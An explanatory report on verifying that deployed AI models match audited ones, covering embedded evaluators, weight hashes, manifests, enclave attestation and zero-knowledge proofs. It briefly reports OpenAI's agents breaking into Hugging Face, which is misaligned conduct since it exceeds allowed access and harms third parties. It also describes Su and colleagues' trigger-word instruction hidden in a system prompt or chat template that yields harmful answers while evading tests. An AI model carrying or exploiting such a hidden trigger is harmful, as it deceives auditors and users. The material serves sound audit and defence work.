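An auditor inside the company could, in principle, see both the tested model and the systems that serve customers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in large banks.

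METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms are clearly better than earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it requested no redactions. But readers may not see the evidence that reviewers can access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement described. METR could share its main conclusions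 about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In November OpenAI announced four narrower arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each assessment, and two of the assessors have published details of their own:

| Assessor | Purpose | Material to examine |
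| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
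| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and selected tests and transcripts |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

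Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access.

### Do the embedded assessors check what is in production?

None of the four OpenAI assessments has the stated purpose of confirming which weights are used to answer customers' questions. OpenAI says the first phase focuses on models during training and internal use. METR's announced work at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and company practices. That could include checking which weights are used for customers, but the announced work does not specifically call for it.

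The assessors have a good reason for these priorities, since a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But an evaluator who focuses on earlier stages spends less time on the served model, and may leave a customer's question about that model unanswered.

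An embedded auditor could check whether the deployed model is the tested one with fairly little extra work. The auditor would compute a hash of the snapshot's weights during testing. On an unannounced day, the auditor would hash the weight file that the production servers load and record the system prompt, filters and routing rules. The auditor would still depend on the company's systems to show which file is really in use. Publishing the result should be easy, since "match" or "no match" reveals nothing about the weights. An information barrier gives a warhead inspector the same kind of answer.

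OpenAI's publication rules affect how an assessor could support such a finding. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a particular checkpoint was in production, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before reporting it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal.

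Transluce is allowed to publish results only about released models, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full findings. This restriction makes it more important for readers of the public report to know that the copy Transluce examined at OpenAI is the one customers reach under the same name.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), developers of the most advanced models committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. That access could cover checking whether the released model is the one that was tested, because deployment includes the systems that determine which weights customers use.

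## Nine providers in 2026: version names, weight hashes and what an outsider can check

Most people who rely on an audit have no access inside the company, so they have to work from what the provider publishes and what its service returns. In a study published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall measured how much outsiders can confirm from these sources. They examined nine providers that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, companies such as Together AI and Groq that run other developers' models for paying customers.

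Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, retirement notices and safety reports, plus four for hosts only. One rater answered them all using public documents and ordinary access to each API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. The rater collected more than 270 pieces of evidence, and a co-author checked whether it justified each score. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for a counterexample. But nobody scored the providers a second time from scratch, so it is unclear how often two raters would have disagreed.

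| What the study looked for | Providers, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented name that always means the same snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name currently means | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for an outsider to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

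Seven of the nine providers publish safety figures, so the zero in the last row does not come from a lack of testing. Anthropic is the partial success in the row above. Since Claude 4.6, each of its model names has referred to one fixed snapshot. It gets only partial credit because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 includes the figures, described earlier, that combine several snapshots.

The score of zero depends on how strictly one reads the scoring guide's question, which is whether public information lets an outsider connect the model behind the API to a published evaluation. The name "Claude Opus 4.7" arguably makes that connection possible. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because the model name in an API response is the provider's own statement, and nothing public shows that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match the evaluated ones. On this stricter reading, a provider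 could not earn a point just by improving its labels.

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8. Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, so the rater could inspect less of it. The researchers stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence and is not a sign of misconduct.

People who use a chatbot website know even less than API customers about which model version they are getting. Seven of the nine providers also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

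### Names that move

A detailed safety report can still leave it unclear which model was tested, as happened with GPT-5. METR and OpenAI's own 40-page report both use the name gpt-5-thinking, but API customers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI's report gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main without stating which dated snapshot produced them. A customer might guess from the date but could not check the guess.

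The name deepseek-chat is a more extreme case. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under that name between May 2024 and December 2025, two of them a week apart. Some changed the model's abilities a great deal. The March 2025 release raised the score on a mathematics contest from 39.6% to 59.4%. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

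DeepSeek announced all these changes, so they were not silent updates in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. If an audit of deepseek-chat gives its date, a reader can look up which model the name referred to that day, but can no longer reach that model through the same name.

A version number in the name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same either. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash in April 2026 as a preview and replaced it on July 31 with a version that had been trained further. Since September 10, requests for deepseek-v4-flash have gone to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. A model that an auditor tested under that name in May has therefore been replaced twice.

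The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service adds default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI says it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision it uses.

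### Referential security

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property "referential stability". It is the core of "referential security", an approach to AI evaluation that they proposed in May 2026. The approach also covers whether later readers can tell which system a safety claim is about.

A name i leads to a configuration, written r(i). The name is stable over a context C if every request made within C reaches the same configuration. A context might be all European customers during 2026, or one research group during one week. A safety claim is bound if the name it relies on is stable over the whole context in which people will use the claim, and unbound otherwise.

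DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-chat on June 28, 2024. If only the model version matters, the claim from an audit in early June was bound for readers who used the service until then and unbound for those who used it in July.

Git, the most common system for tracking versions of software, has three ways to refer to a version. A branch name moves to the newest version by design. A tag is supposed to stay on one version, but its owner can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it can't be moved to different content. The name deepseek-chat works like a branch name, and a dated snapshot works like a tag, fixed for as long as the provider keeps its promise.

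Some providers offer extra information, such as OpenAI's server codes. The codes for GPT-4.1 came from a survey in which Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests to six model names. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, so none was stable by this measure. The codes did allow a modest check of OpenAI's documented claim that the general name "gpt-4o" pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. Of the 129 codes seen for that snapshot, 121 also appeared for the general name, which fits that claim. But OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

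### How a weight hash works

A weight hash identifies a model file the way a commit hash identifies a version of software. The usual function, SHA-256, reads the file from beginning to end in 64-byte blocks and scrambles each block into a running 256-bit value. The value left after the last block is the hash, normally written as 64 characters.

Suppose Larch has 70 billion weights and stores each in two bytes. The file is 140 gigabytes, and a computer that processes one gigabyte a second needs a little over two minutes to hash it. The same file always gives the same hash. If one bit of the file differs, on average 60 of the hash's 64 characters change.

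The party being checked writes the file, as with the punched card, so it matters that nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Publishing the hash reveals almost nothing about the model. It doesn't need the random padding that the Princeton card did, because nobody can guess 70 billion numbers, whereas a weapons designer might guess 12. But if Larch were an unaltered copy of someone else's openly published model, anyone could hash the public file and discover the match.

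#### Checking part of a file

With a single hash, an auditor has to read the whole file to check any part of it. A hash tree removes this limitation. A program cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until only one value, the root hash, remains.

With eight blocks, this takes three rounds of pairing. To check block 3, an auditor hashes it and combines the result with the hash of block 4 to get the hash for blocks 3 and 4. The auditor combines that with the hash for blocks 1 and 2, and then combines the result with the hash for blocks 5 to 8. If the final hash matches the known root, block 3 is authentic. The auditor needs only one block and three hashes, and never sees the other seven blocks. For Larch, split into 140,000 one-megabyte blocks, the auditor would need one block and 18 hashes.

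An auditor could therefore check a production server quickly by picking 20 blocks at random and comparing them with the root recorded during the audit. An entirely different model would differ in practically every block, so the first block checked would expose it. But a single altered weight affects only one block, and 20 random picks would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of finding it.

A model consists of several files, including the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that the publisher hash each file separately, and very large files in portions. The publisher then puts all the hashes in a flat list called a manifest, and a hash of that list, the root hash, can identify the whole model. Because the files are hashed separately, computers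 can process many at once, and a user who needs only some of them can check just those.

#### Signing the list

A hash identifies a file but not who made it. To show who made it, the publisher signs the manifest with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format for this. One signature covers the whole manifest, so adding, removing or replacing a file invalidates the signature.

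The user must still know whose key made the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a solution that uses Sigstore's public services for signing software. The program that trains the model proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. A rogue employee who tried to release a model under the company's name would leave an entry there that others could find.

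NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. To check one, a user verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. A match shows that nobody has altered the files since NVIDIA signed them, but not that the model is safe or performs well.

Google, which helped develop the signing software, says it lets users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. This is true only for users who have the model's files, because the check requires hashing them. Someone who sends questions to a remote service would have to trust the provider to run the check.

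CoSAI also describes a use that suits auditors better, in which someone other than the developer signs a statement that the model with a particular hash has a particular property, such as a score of 97% on a given refusal test. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, such a statement names the audited weights in a way that cannot drift. It also resembles the signed TRIS template, except that a TRIS key combines random numbers from the host and the inspector, whereas here each party signs alone.

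### Three changes to Larch

How useful an exact check is depends on what it checks. Suppose an auditor has recorded the hash of Larch's January weights, and the company then makes one of the following changes.

| Change | Weight hash | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips the last bit of one weight | Different | Practically the same |
| Converts the weights from 16 to 8 bits | Different | Slightly different |
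| Adds "Never refuse a medical question" to the system prompt | The same | Possibly very different |

Flipping the last bit of one weight in a model with 70 billion changes that weight by at most about a tenth of a percent. No user would notice, but the new hash would be completely different. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether the weights changed, but not by how much. The TRIS score, by contrast, rises gradually as the test item departs from the template.

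The 8-bit copy poses a more practical problem, because customers receive it after March and its hash can't show that it derives from the audited model. Even saving the same weights in a different file format would produce a new hash. CoSAI says that whoever makes a quantized copy should sign it as a new model. The signature identifies the copy but doesn't establish whether the audit applies to it. An auditor could test the copy directly. If the conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor could instead run it on the audited weights and check whether the resulting hash matches that of the copy in production. A match would prove that the copy came from the audited weights, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the loss of precision matters.

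The new prompt is the dangerous case because the weight hash still matches. The match correctly shows that the weights are the audited ones, but a customer may also take it to mean that the audited refusal rate still describes the service, which may no longer be true.

### Hashing every component

The obvious remedy is to hash the other parts too. In October 2026, Su, Xiang and colleagues tested this in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They divided an AI service into six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the document search, the supporting software, and a postprocessor that edits answers before users see them. They recorded a hash of each in a manifest. Then they altered one component at a time and compared how well checking the manifest and judging the answers detected the change.

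None of the three evaluators tested came close to separating altered systems from unaltered ones by judging their answers. Simple scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the answers from altered systems, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model acting as judge, accepted 94.1%. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting alterations. Their figures support this only loosely, because GPT-5-nano also accepted more of the unaltered system's answers, 99.7% compared with 97.6% for the rules. The gap between the acceptance rates for unaltered and altered systems is a fairer measure. It was 9.0 percentage points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized judge, and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so it doesn't shrink steadily as evaluators get stronger.

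The manifest detected every alteration, which was inevitable because each one changed a listed component. It also showed which component had changed. In the paper's worked example, the hash of the system prompt changed from a value beginning c23ca1 to one beginning f957c9, and the other five entries matched.

#### A change that tests cannot find

In the most worrying experiment, a hidden instruction in the system prompt took effect only when a certain word appeared in the question. On the ordinary tests, which never used the word, the altered system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 prompts containing the word, 81% of the answers were harmful. With two other models, the figures were 48% and 100%. Adding the instruction did not change the weights, so the weight hash stayed the same.

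Su and colleagues also prove a limit on what testing can achieve here. Let ε be the average distance between the two systems' answers on the test questions, on a scale from 0 (the same answers with the same probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). For any test that uses N questions drawn at random:

P(flags the altered system) − P(flags the original) ≤ N × ε

If ε is 0.0001, 100 questions can improve on guessing by at most one percentage point, and no number of questions helps if ε is zero. The auditor would have to ask different questions, but may not know which ones.

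#### What the manifest leaves out

A manifest check can detect changes only in the components the manifest lists. When Su and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, a third of the answers changed, but the check passed because the manifest did not include the temperature. They then moved the hidden instruction from the system prompt to the chat template, which formats a conversation before it reaches the model. The manifest did not include the template either, so this version passed the check. It also passed the ordinary tests, yet gave harmful answers to 86% of the trigger prompts. They recommend that manifests include the template and that evaluators publish which components they hashed.

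The check also produces false alarms. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning caused a mismatch, even though every decision stayed the same. Su and colleagues treat a mismatch as a reason for a person to investigate, which seems right, but a provider that edits its prompt every week would need someone to investigate every week. Rules about which changes call for a new audit are a separate matter.

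They used invented tasks and models with at most 20 billion parameters, so the percentages of harmful answers may not carry over to larger commercial systems. The logic of the manifest does not depend on model size.

A manifest for Larch would need at least three entries beyond Su and colleagues' six: the medical filter, the rule that sends short questions elsewhere, and the small model that answers them. If the company inserts the current date into the system prompt, the hash of the full prompt changes every day, so the company would have to hash the fixed text and describe the variable part separately. A competitor could also guess short entries by hashing a few hundred plausible settings and seeing which one matches the published value. To prevent this, the provider can add random padding to these entries, as the Princeton group did for its punched card, and reveal the padding only to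 the auditor.

### Does Replicate already offer this?

Abraham and Bucknall argue that at least one provider has already solved the technical problem. Replicate, a host that runs mostly openly published models, identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. They write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-identical to the evaluated one. They take this as evidence that other providers could do the same but have not done so.

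In practice the check is weaker than that. According to Replicate's instructions for developers, a customer sends a 64-character version ID with the request, and the response repeats it. The customer can confirm that the two IDs match, but has not hashed anything.

The ID also identifies a package, which holds the model's software and instructions for running it. In an example on the page for Replicate's packaging tool on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a setup program loads the weights from a file when the package starts. If that file is inside the package, a hash of the package covers the weights. But a developer could instead write a setup program that downloads the weights from a web address. Someone could then replace the file at that address without changing the package or its ID.

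Some models on Replicate have no fixed version that customers can request. Replicate's *official models* page lists more than 100 models that the company maintains itself, including a version of Meta's Llama 3. Customers call these by name alone, and Replicate promises to keep them up to date with the latest version. This is convenient for most users, but an auditor would want an identifier that always refers to the same version, as a commit hash does.

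Even if the ID is an accurate hash of everything, including the weights, it doesn't prove which model produced an answer, because the host reports it. Replicate's computers could attach the same 64-character ID to an answer from any model, through a routing mistake or on purpose. In the Princeton protocol, the inspector watches a machine compute the card's hash and has some reason to trust the machine. A customer of a remote service can't watch the computation and has no similar reason to trust the computer that runs it. Proof that the running process loaded the hashed bytes would have to come from an auditor on site or a statement signed by the hardware.

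Abraham and Bucknall's claim therefore holds if the host is honest and competent. That is enough for a researcher who wants to repeat last year's experiment and mainly worries about an unannounced upgrade. Fixed version IDs would have spared Facchini some of the trouble with models that disappeared or changed. They also make lying riskier for the host, because a leaked log or a former employee could later show that a specific ID was false. But the ID doesn't prove to an auditor that the host isn't hiding a change, and Replicate is a weaker precedent for closed providers than the study suggests.

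### What hashes settle

For initialization, a hash records exactly which file the auditor tested, provided the auditor computed it from that file. It does not show how the file was made. Signing can help a little. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. If the training system signed each checkpoint when saving it, an assessor could later confirm that a checkpoint from OpenAI or Anthropic was one of those files. The assessor would still have to trust the training system. Google states this assumption for its own signing software.

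Hashes work best for detecting substitution, but only for people who can access the model file. Anyone who downloads open weights can detect with certainty whether the file has been swapped. On a provider's server, a matching hash shows only that the right file was on the disk at the time of the check. The server might have loaded another file, or might load one an hour later. CoSAI recommends checking the hash immediately before the model is loaded into memory, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Detecting changes to the prompt or filters requires a manifest that lists the prompt and filters.

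Hashes can't show whether a provider has disclosed every model it runs. Larch's maker could publish a correct, signed manifest for the audited snapshot and leave out the small model that has answered short questions since June. Sigstore's public log would list every model the company had signed through it, but the company could still run unsigned models.

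## Tying an audit to each answer: Attestable Audits and zero-knowledge proofs

When a remote service reports a matching version ID, the customer still has to trust that the provider is reporting it truthfully. Stronger evidence has to come from the computation that produced the answer. A chip can sign a statement about the software and weights it has loaded, or the provider can attach a mathematical proof that particular weights produced that answer to the customer's question.

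### Remote attestation

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps the owner's own software out. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the enclave is running:

1. The enclave starts, and the hardware hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
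2. The program inside creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in the enclave.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. The signing key is built in, and nobody is meant to be able to extract it.
4. The person checking verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the hash of the software they expect.
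5. If both checks succeed, that person encrypts their data with the enclave's public key, so only this enclave can read it.

The signed report is called the attestation. If it did not include the public key, the machine's owner could show a genuine report from one enclave and then answer questions on a different computer. The person checking can also send a random number for the report to include, so the owner can't reuse an old report.

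An enclave does much the same job as the information barrier in a warhead inspection, except that it comes from a chip maker or cloud company rather than from the host. The provider and the auditor can both rely on that company if they accept it as neutral.

### Three protocols

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use remote attestation to connect an audit to the model's later answers. They assume that the provider will not show anyone the weights, that the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret, and that a third company may own the computers.

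An optional preparation protocol makes a smaller, quantized copy of the model. The provider checks an enclave's attestation, then uploads the encrypted model. The enclave decrypts the model, quantizes it, and hashes both the original and the copy. The hardware signs the two hashes together, and the enclave publishes the signed pair in a public transparency log. The provider gets the copy back encrypted. Anyone can then confirm that the copy came from the original without seeing either file.

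In the audit protocol, the provider uploads the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that stops a malicious test or model from tampering with everything else. Only one overall result comes out, for example a refusal rate of 97%. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to the hash of the model and the hash of the test. The enclave hashes the same file that it tests, so a provider cannot have one model audited and then submit the hash of another. (In the paper's pseudocode, the signed data contain only the two hashes, although the text says that the attestation covers the result too. Anyone building the system should follow the text, or a cheat could attach a different score to a genuine signature.)

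The serving protocol starts a new enclave, which downloads the signed records from the log. When the provider loads a model, the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the records. This check would have prevented Larch's September version from answering any questions under the January audit.

### Following one prompt

Suppose Larch's maker adopts the scheme, and a customer wants to ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Her software fetches the serving enclave's attestation. It verifies the manufacturer's signature, confirms that the measurement matches the published serving software, and finds the audit record that the attestation refers to. It then encrypts and sends the question.

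The enclave runs the model and returns the answer with a new attestation, which covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score. The user can compare these with the log and keep the attestation. If the answer turns out to be dangerous, she can show a regulator what a model with a 97% audit score told her.

She still has to trust several parties. The hardware manufacturer, which in the prototype is Amazon Web Services, has to protect the signing keys and keep the enclave isolated. Amazon also owns the computers. Someone competent must have read the enclave's software, which is public and can be rebuilt by anyone to check its hash. She also depends on the auditor, because the questions are secret and she cannot judge whether a score of 97% on them means much. Researchers have published attacks on enclave hardware, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not a guarantee.

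Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on enclaves from several manufacturers and letting each person choose which signature to believe. This weakens secrecy, since a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves to get the weights.

The audit record also covers less of the deployment configuration than she might assume. The audit program uses its own system prompt, and Schnabl and colleagues used a different one for each benchmark. Larch's commercial prompt, medical filter and routing rules would sit in the serving enclave. If the company builds them into the measured software, changing them changes the measurement, which an alert customer can notice. But the enclave compares only the model's hash with the audit record, so the model would still load if the company added "Never refuse a medical question" to the prompt. To prevent this, the audit record could include a manifest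 of components like the one that Su and colleagues tested, and the serving enclave could start only if every entry matched.

The protection applies only to answers that arrive with an attestation, and a provider may also serve traffic outside the enclave.

### What the prototype cost

The team built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and stored its weights at 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, news articles to summarize, and user messages that might provoke toxic replies.

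| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision of the weights | 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these speeds, a 300-token answer takes about two minutes and 40 seconds in the enclave and a second and a half on the GPU.

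The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction and conclusion is the ratio of the ordinary CPU's cost to the GPU's. Most of the extra cost comes from running on a CPU instead of a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave is only 10% slower than the ordinary CPU, but it costs 2.2 times as much because it needs a larger rented machine, part of which has to run the host system.

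The timings leave out copying the model into the enclave, which took up to two minutes. Each user session gets a fresh enclave so that no trace of one customer's questions remains for the next. A real service would therefore need to keep a stock of enclaves with the model already loaded, or make customers wait while it loads.

### Quantized from the same model, but not the same model

Schnabl and colleagues intend the preparation protocol partly for a provider that audits the quantized copy, because it fits in the enclave, and then serves the full model. They describe the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But the signed pair of hashes proves only that a specific program turned one file into the other, not that the two models behave alike.

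The results in "Attestable Audits" are a reason for caution. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the 4-bit copy in the enclave, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce with 500 questions. The two set-ups differed in context size as well as precision. Some of the gap came from replies that the scoring program could not read, and leaving those out raises the 4-bit copy's score to 57.4%.

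The team also compared copies quantized to 2, 4 and 8 bits, which gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. The test is too small to confirm their suggestion that even aggressive quantization may barely affect toxicity, though they may be right. If one copy's true rate were 2.4% and another's 4.8%, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about half the time. Auditing the exact version that customers will use removes the need to know how quantization affects toxicity, and better hardware now makes such an audit easier.

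### Enclaves with GPUs

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can work as part of an enclave. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, reports that on NVIDIA's Hopper chips this adds less than 7% overhead to most language-model queries, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data between the CPU and the GPU. An extra 7% would raise the prototype's GPU price of $0.12 by less than a cent. Schnabl and colleagues had guessed that a production version might still cost five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

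So cost is no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves, but customers cannot use them unless the provider deploys them. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that the provider has to deploy 30 of them, including all those based on cryptography or special hardware.

A few companies now offer attestation. One of them, Tinfoil, runs models in enclaves for paying customers. Tinfoil (2026) explains that in the basic procedure, the hardware measures the software when the enclave starts, before the server reads the weights from disk. The attestation could therefore be correct without identifying the model.

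Tinfoil builds a hash tree over the weight files and puts its root hash into the start-up settings, which the hardware measures. Whenever the server reads a 4-kilobyte block of weights, the operating system checks the block against the root hash and returns an error instead of the data if it doesn't match. An ordinary hash check leaves time between the check and the loading when someone could change the weights, and checking each block as it is read closes that gap. Reading the files takes about 80% longer on a fast drive, but this usually happens only once, when the server starts, and the model then runs at full speed.

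For an open model, anyone can download the published weights, compute the root hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. Customers of a private model can confirm only that the hash is the same as last time.

Cohere, one of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study, offers attestation for a separate product aimed at businesses. Its *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a program that runs on the customer's side and checks the evidence from the CPU and GPU. The program also confirms that the software is on an approved list, that the encryption key belongs to the enclave and that the evidence is fresh. If any check fails, it sends no data. Cohere's app also displays a green shield, but the company warns that the shield does not prove what served a particular request.

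Cohere designed these checks mainly to keep customers' data safe. It lists the firmware, the operating system and the containers that hold the serving software among the measured components, but does not mention the weights. Cohere also publishes the approved values itself. Neither Cohere nor Tinfoil describes a link from the attestation to an audit result, so a customer would have to find an audit report that includes the same hash.

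### When the customer cannot recompute the hash

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal from October with a confusingly similar name, starts from the problem of private models. If the software or weights are secret, a customer can learn from a matching hash that something with that hash is running, but not what it does. Property-based attestation, an idea from 2004, is meant to certify what a program does or does not do, rather than only identify it.

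In Imamura's version, an enclave running software that anyone can inspect audits the secret file and issues a signed certificate that ties the file's hash to the audit's result. The running system later attests to the hash of what it has loaded, and the customer's software checks that the two hashes match. For a language model, the result could be a score on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads.

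This is close to what Schnabl and colleagues proposed, but Imamura works out more of the practical details. The audit and the service can use different kinds of hardware, and a provider can reuse one certificate for any number of deployments. If the manufacturer revokes trust in the hardware or firmware version that issued the certificate, the certificate becomes invalid and somebody has to repeat the audit. Imamura also recommends that a neutral company host the audit enclave, because the developer has a motive to forge certificates and should not have physical access to the machine.

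So far the prototype handles a much easier case. Inside an Intel enclave, it scans a Python script for security flaws and produces a certificate. Imamura describes the language-model version but has not built it.

Neither design fully prevents a provider from choosing which audits to show. Larch's maker could run ten different safety tests in enclaves, fail six, and present genuine certificates for only the four it passed. Imamura says customers should state in advance which test they require and with which settings. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave publish each result itself, which makes a bad score harder to hide. But they do not consider attacks that block messages, and an operator who can cut the enclave's connection might keep the score out of the log.

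### Proofs instead of trusted hardware

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, get rid of the hardware manufacturer. A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that the prover can prepare alone and anyone can check later. The scheme has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a test set and produces a proof for each answer. The proof shows that the committed weights turn this question into this answer, without revealing the weights.
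3. It publishes the proofs together, and anyone can check them and work out the score. If the provider wants to keep the answers private, it can publish a further proof that covers only the score.
4. When a customer later asks a question, the provider supplies the answer and a proof against the same commitment.

If the commitments in steps 2 and 4 match, the weights are the same. This also solves a problem for auditors with only remote access. In the original Larch story, the company could send the auditor a hash of some other file. Here that would fail, because the company could not produce valid proofs for the auditor's test results from a commitment to the wrong weights.

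A proof takes much longer to produce than an answer, so South and colleagues suggest sending the answer at once and the proof afterwards. Customers could also demand proofs only for suspicious or randomly selected answers, though a proof for one answer guarantees nothing about the others.

In principle, proofs can cover training as well. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer commits to the training data and then proves each step of training. The developer can later prove the answer to an auditor's question, such as whether the data include a certain copyrighted work. This would help with claims about a model's history, which no test of the finished model can settle. But the method has been demonstrated in the paper only on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, for as little as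 $108 and $10 per audit respectively. It would not catch a developer who had tampered with the data before committing to them.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone check billions of calculations without repeating them. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and every number in the product is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies the sumcheck protocol, a method for checking such sums, as one of the three main building blocks of these proofs, along with commitments and lookup tables.

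Suppose a provider has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims they add up to 17. Both sides treat the numbers as values of a function f(x, y), with f(0,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 5, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7. Between and beyond these points, f changes linearly in x and in y.

1. The provider adds up over y and sends the resulting line, g(x) = 8 + x. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
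2. The customer picks a random x, say 4, for which g(4) = 12. The provider sends the line h(y) = f(4, y) = 14y − 1. The customer checks that h(0) + h(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
3. The customer picks a random y, say 10, for which h(10) = 139. The provider uses the commitment to prove that f(4, 10) really is 139.

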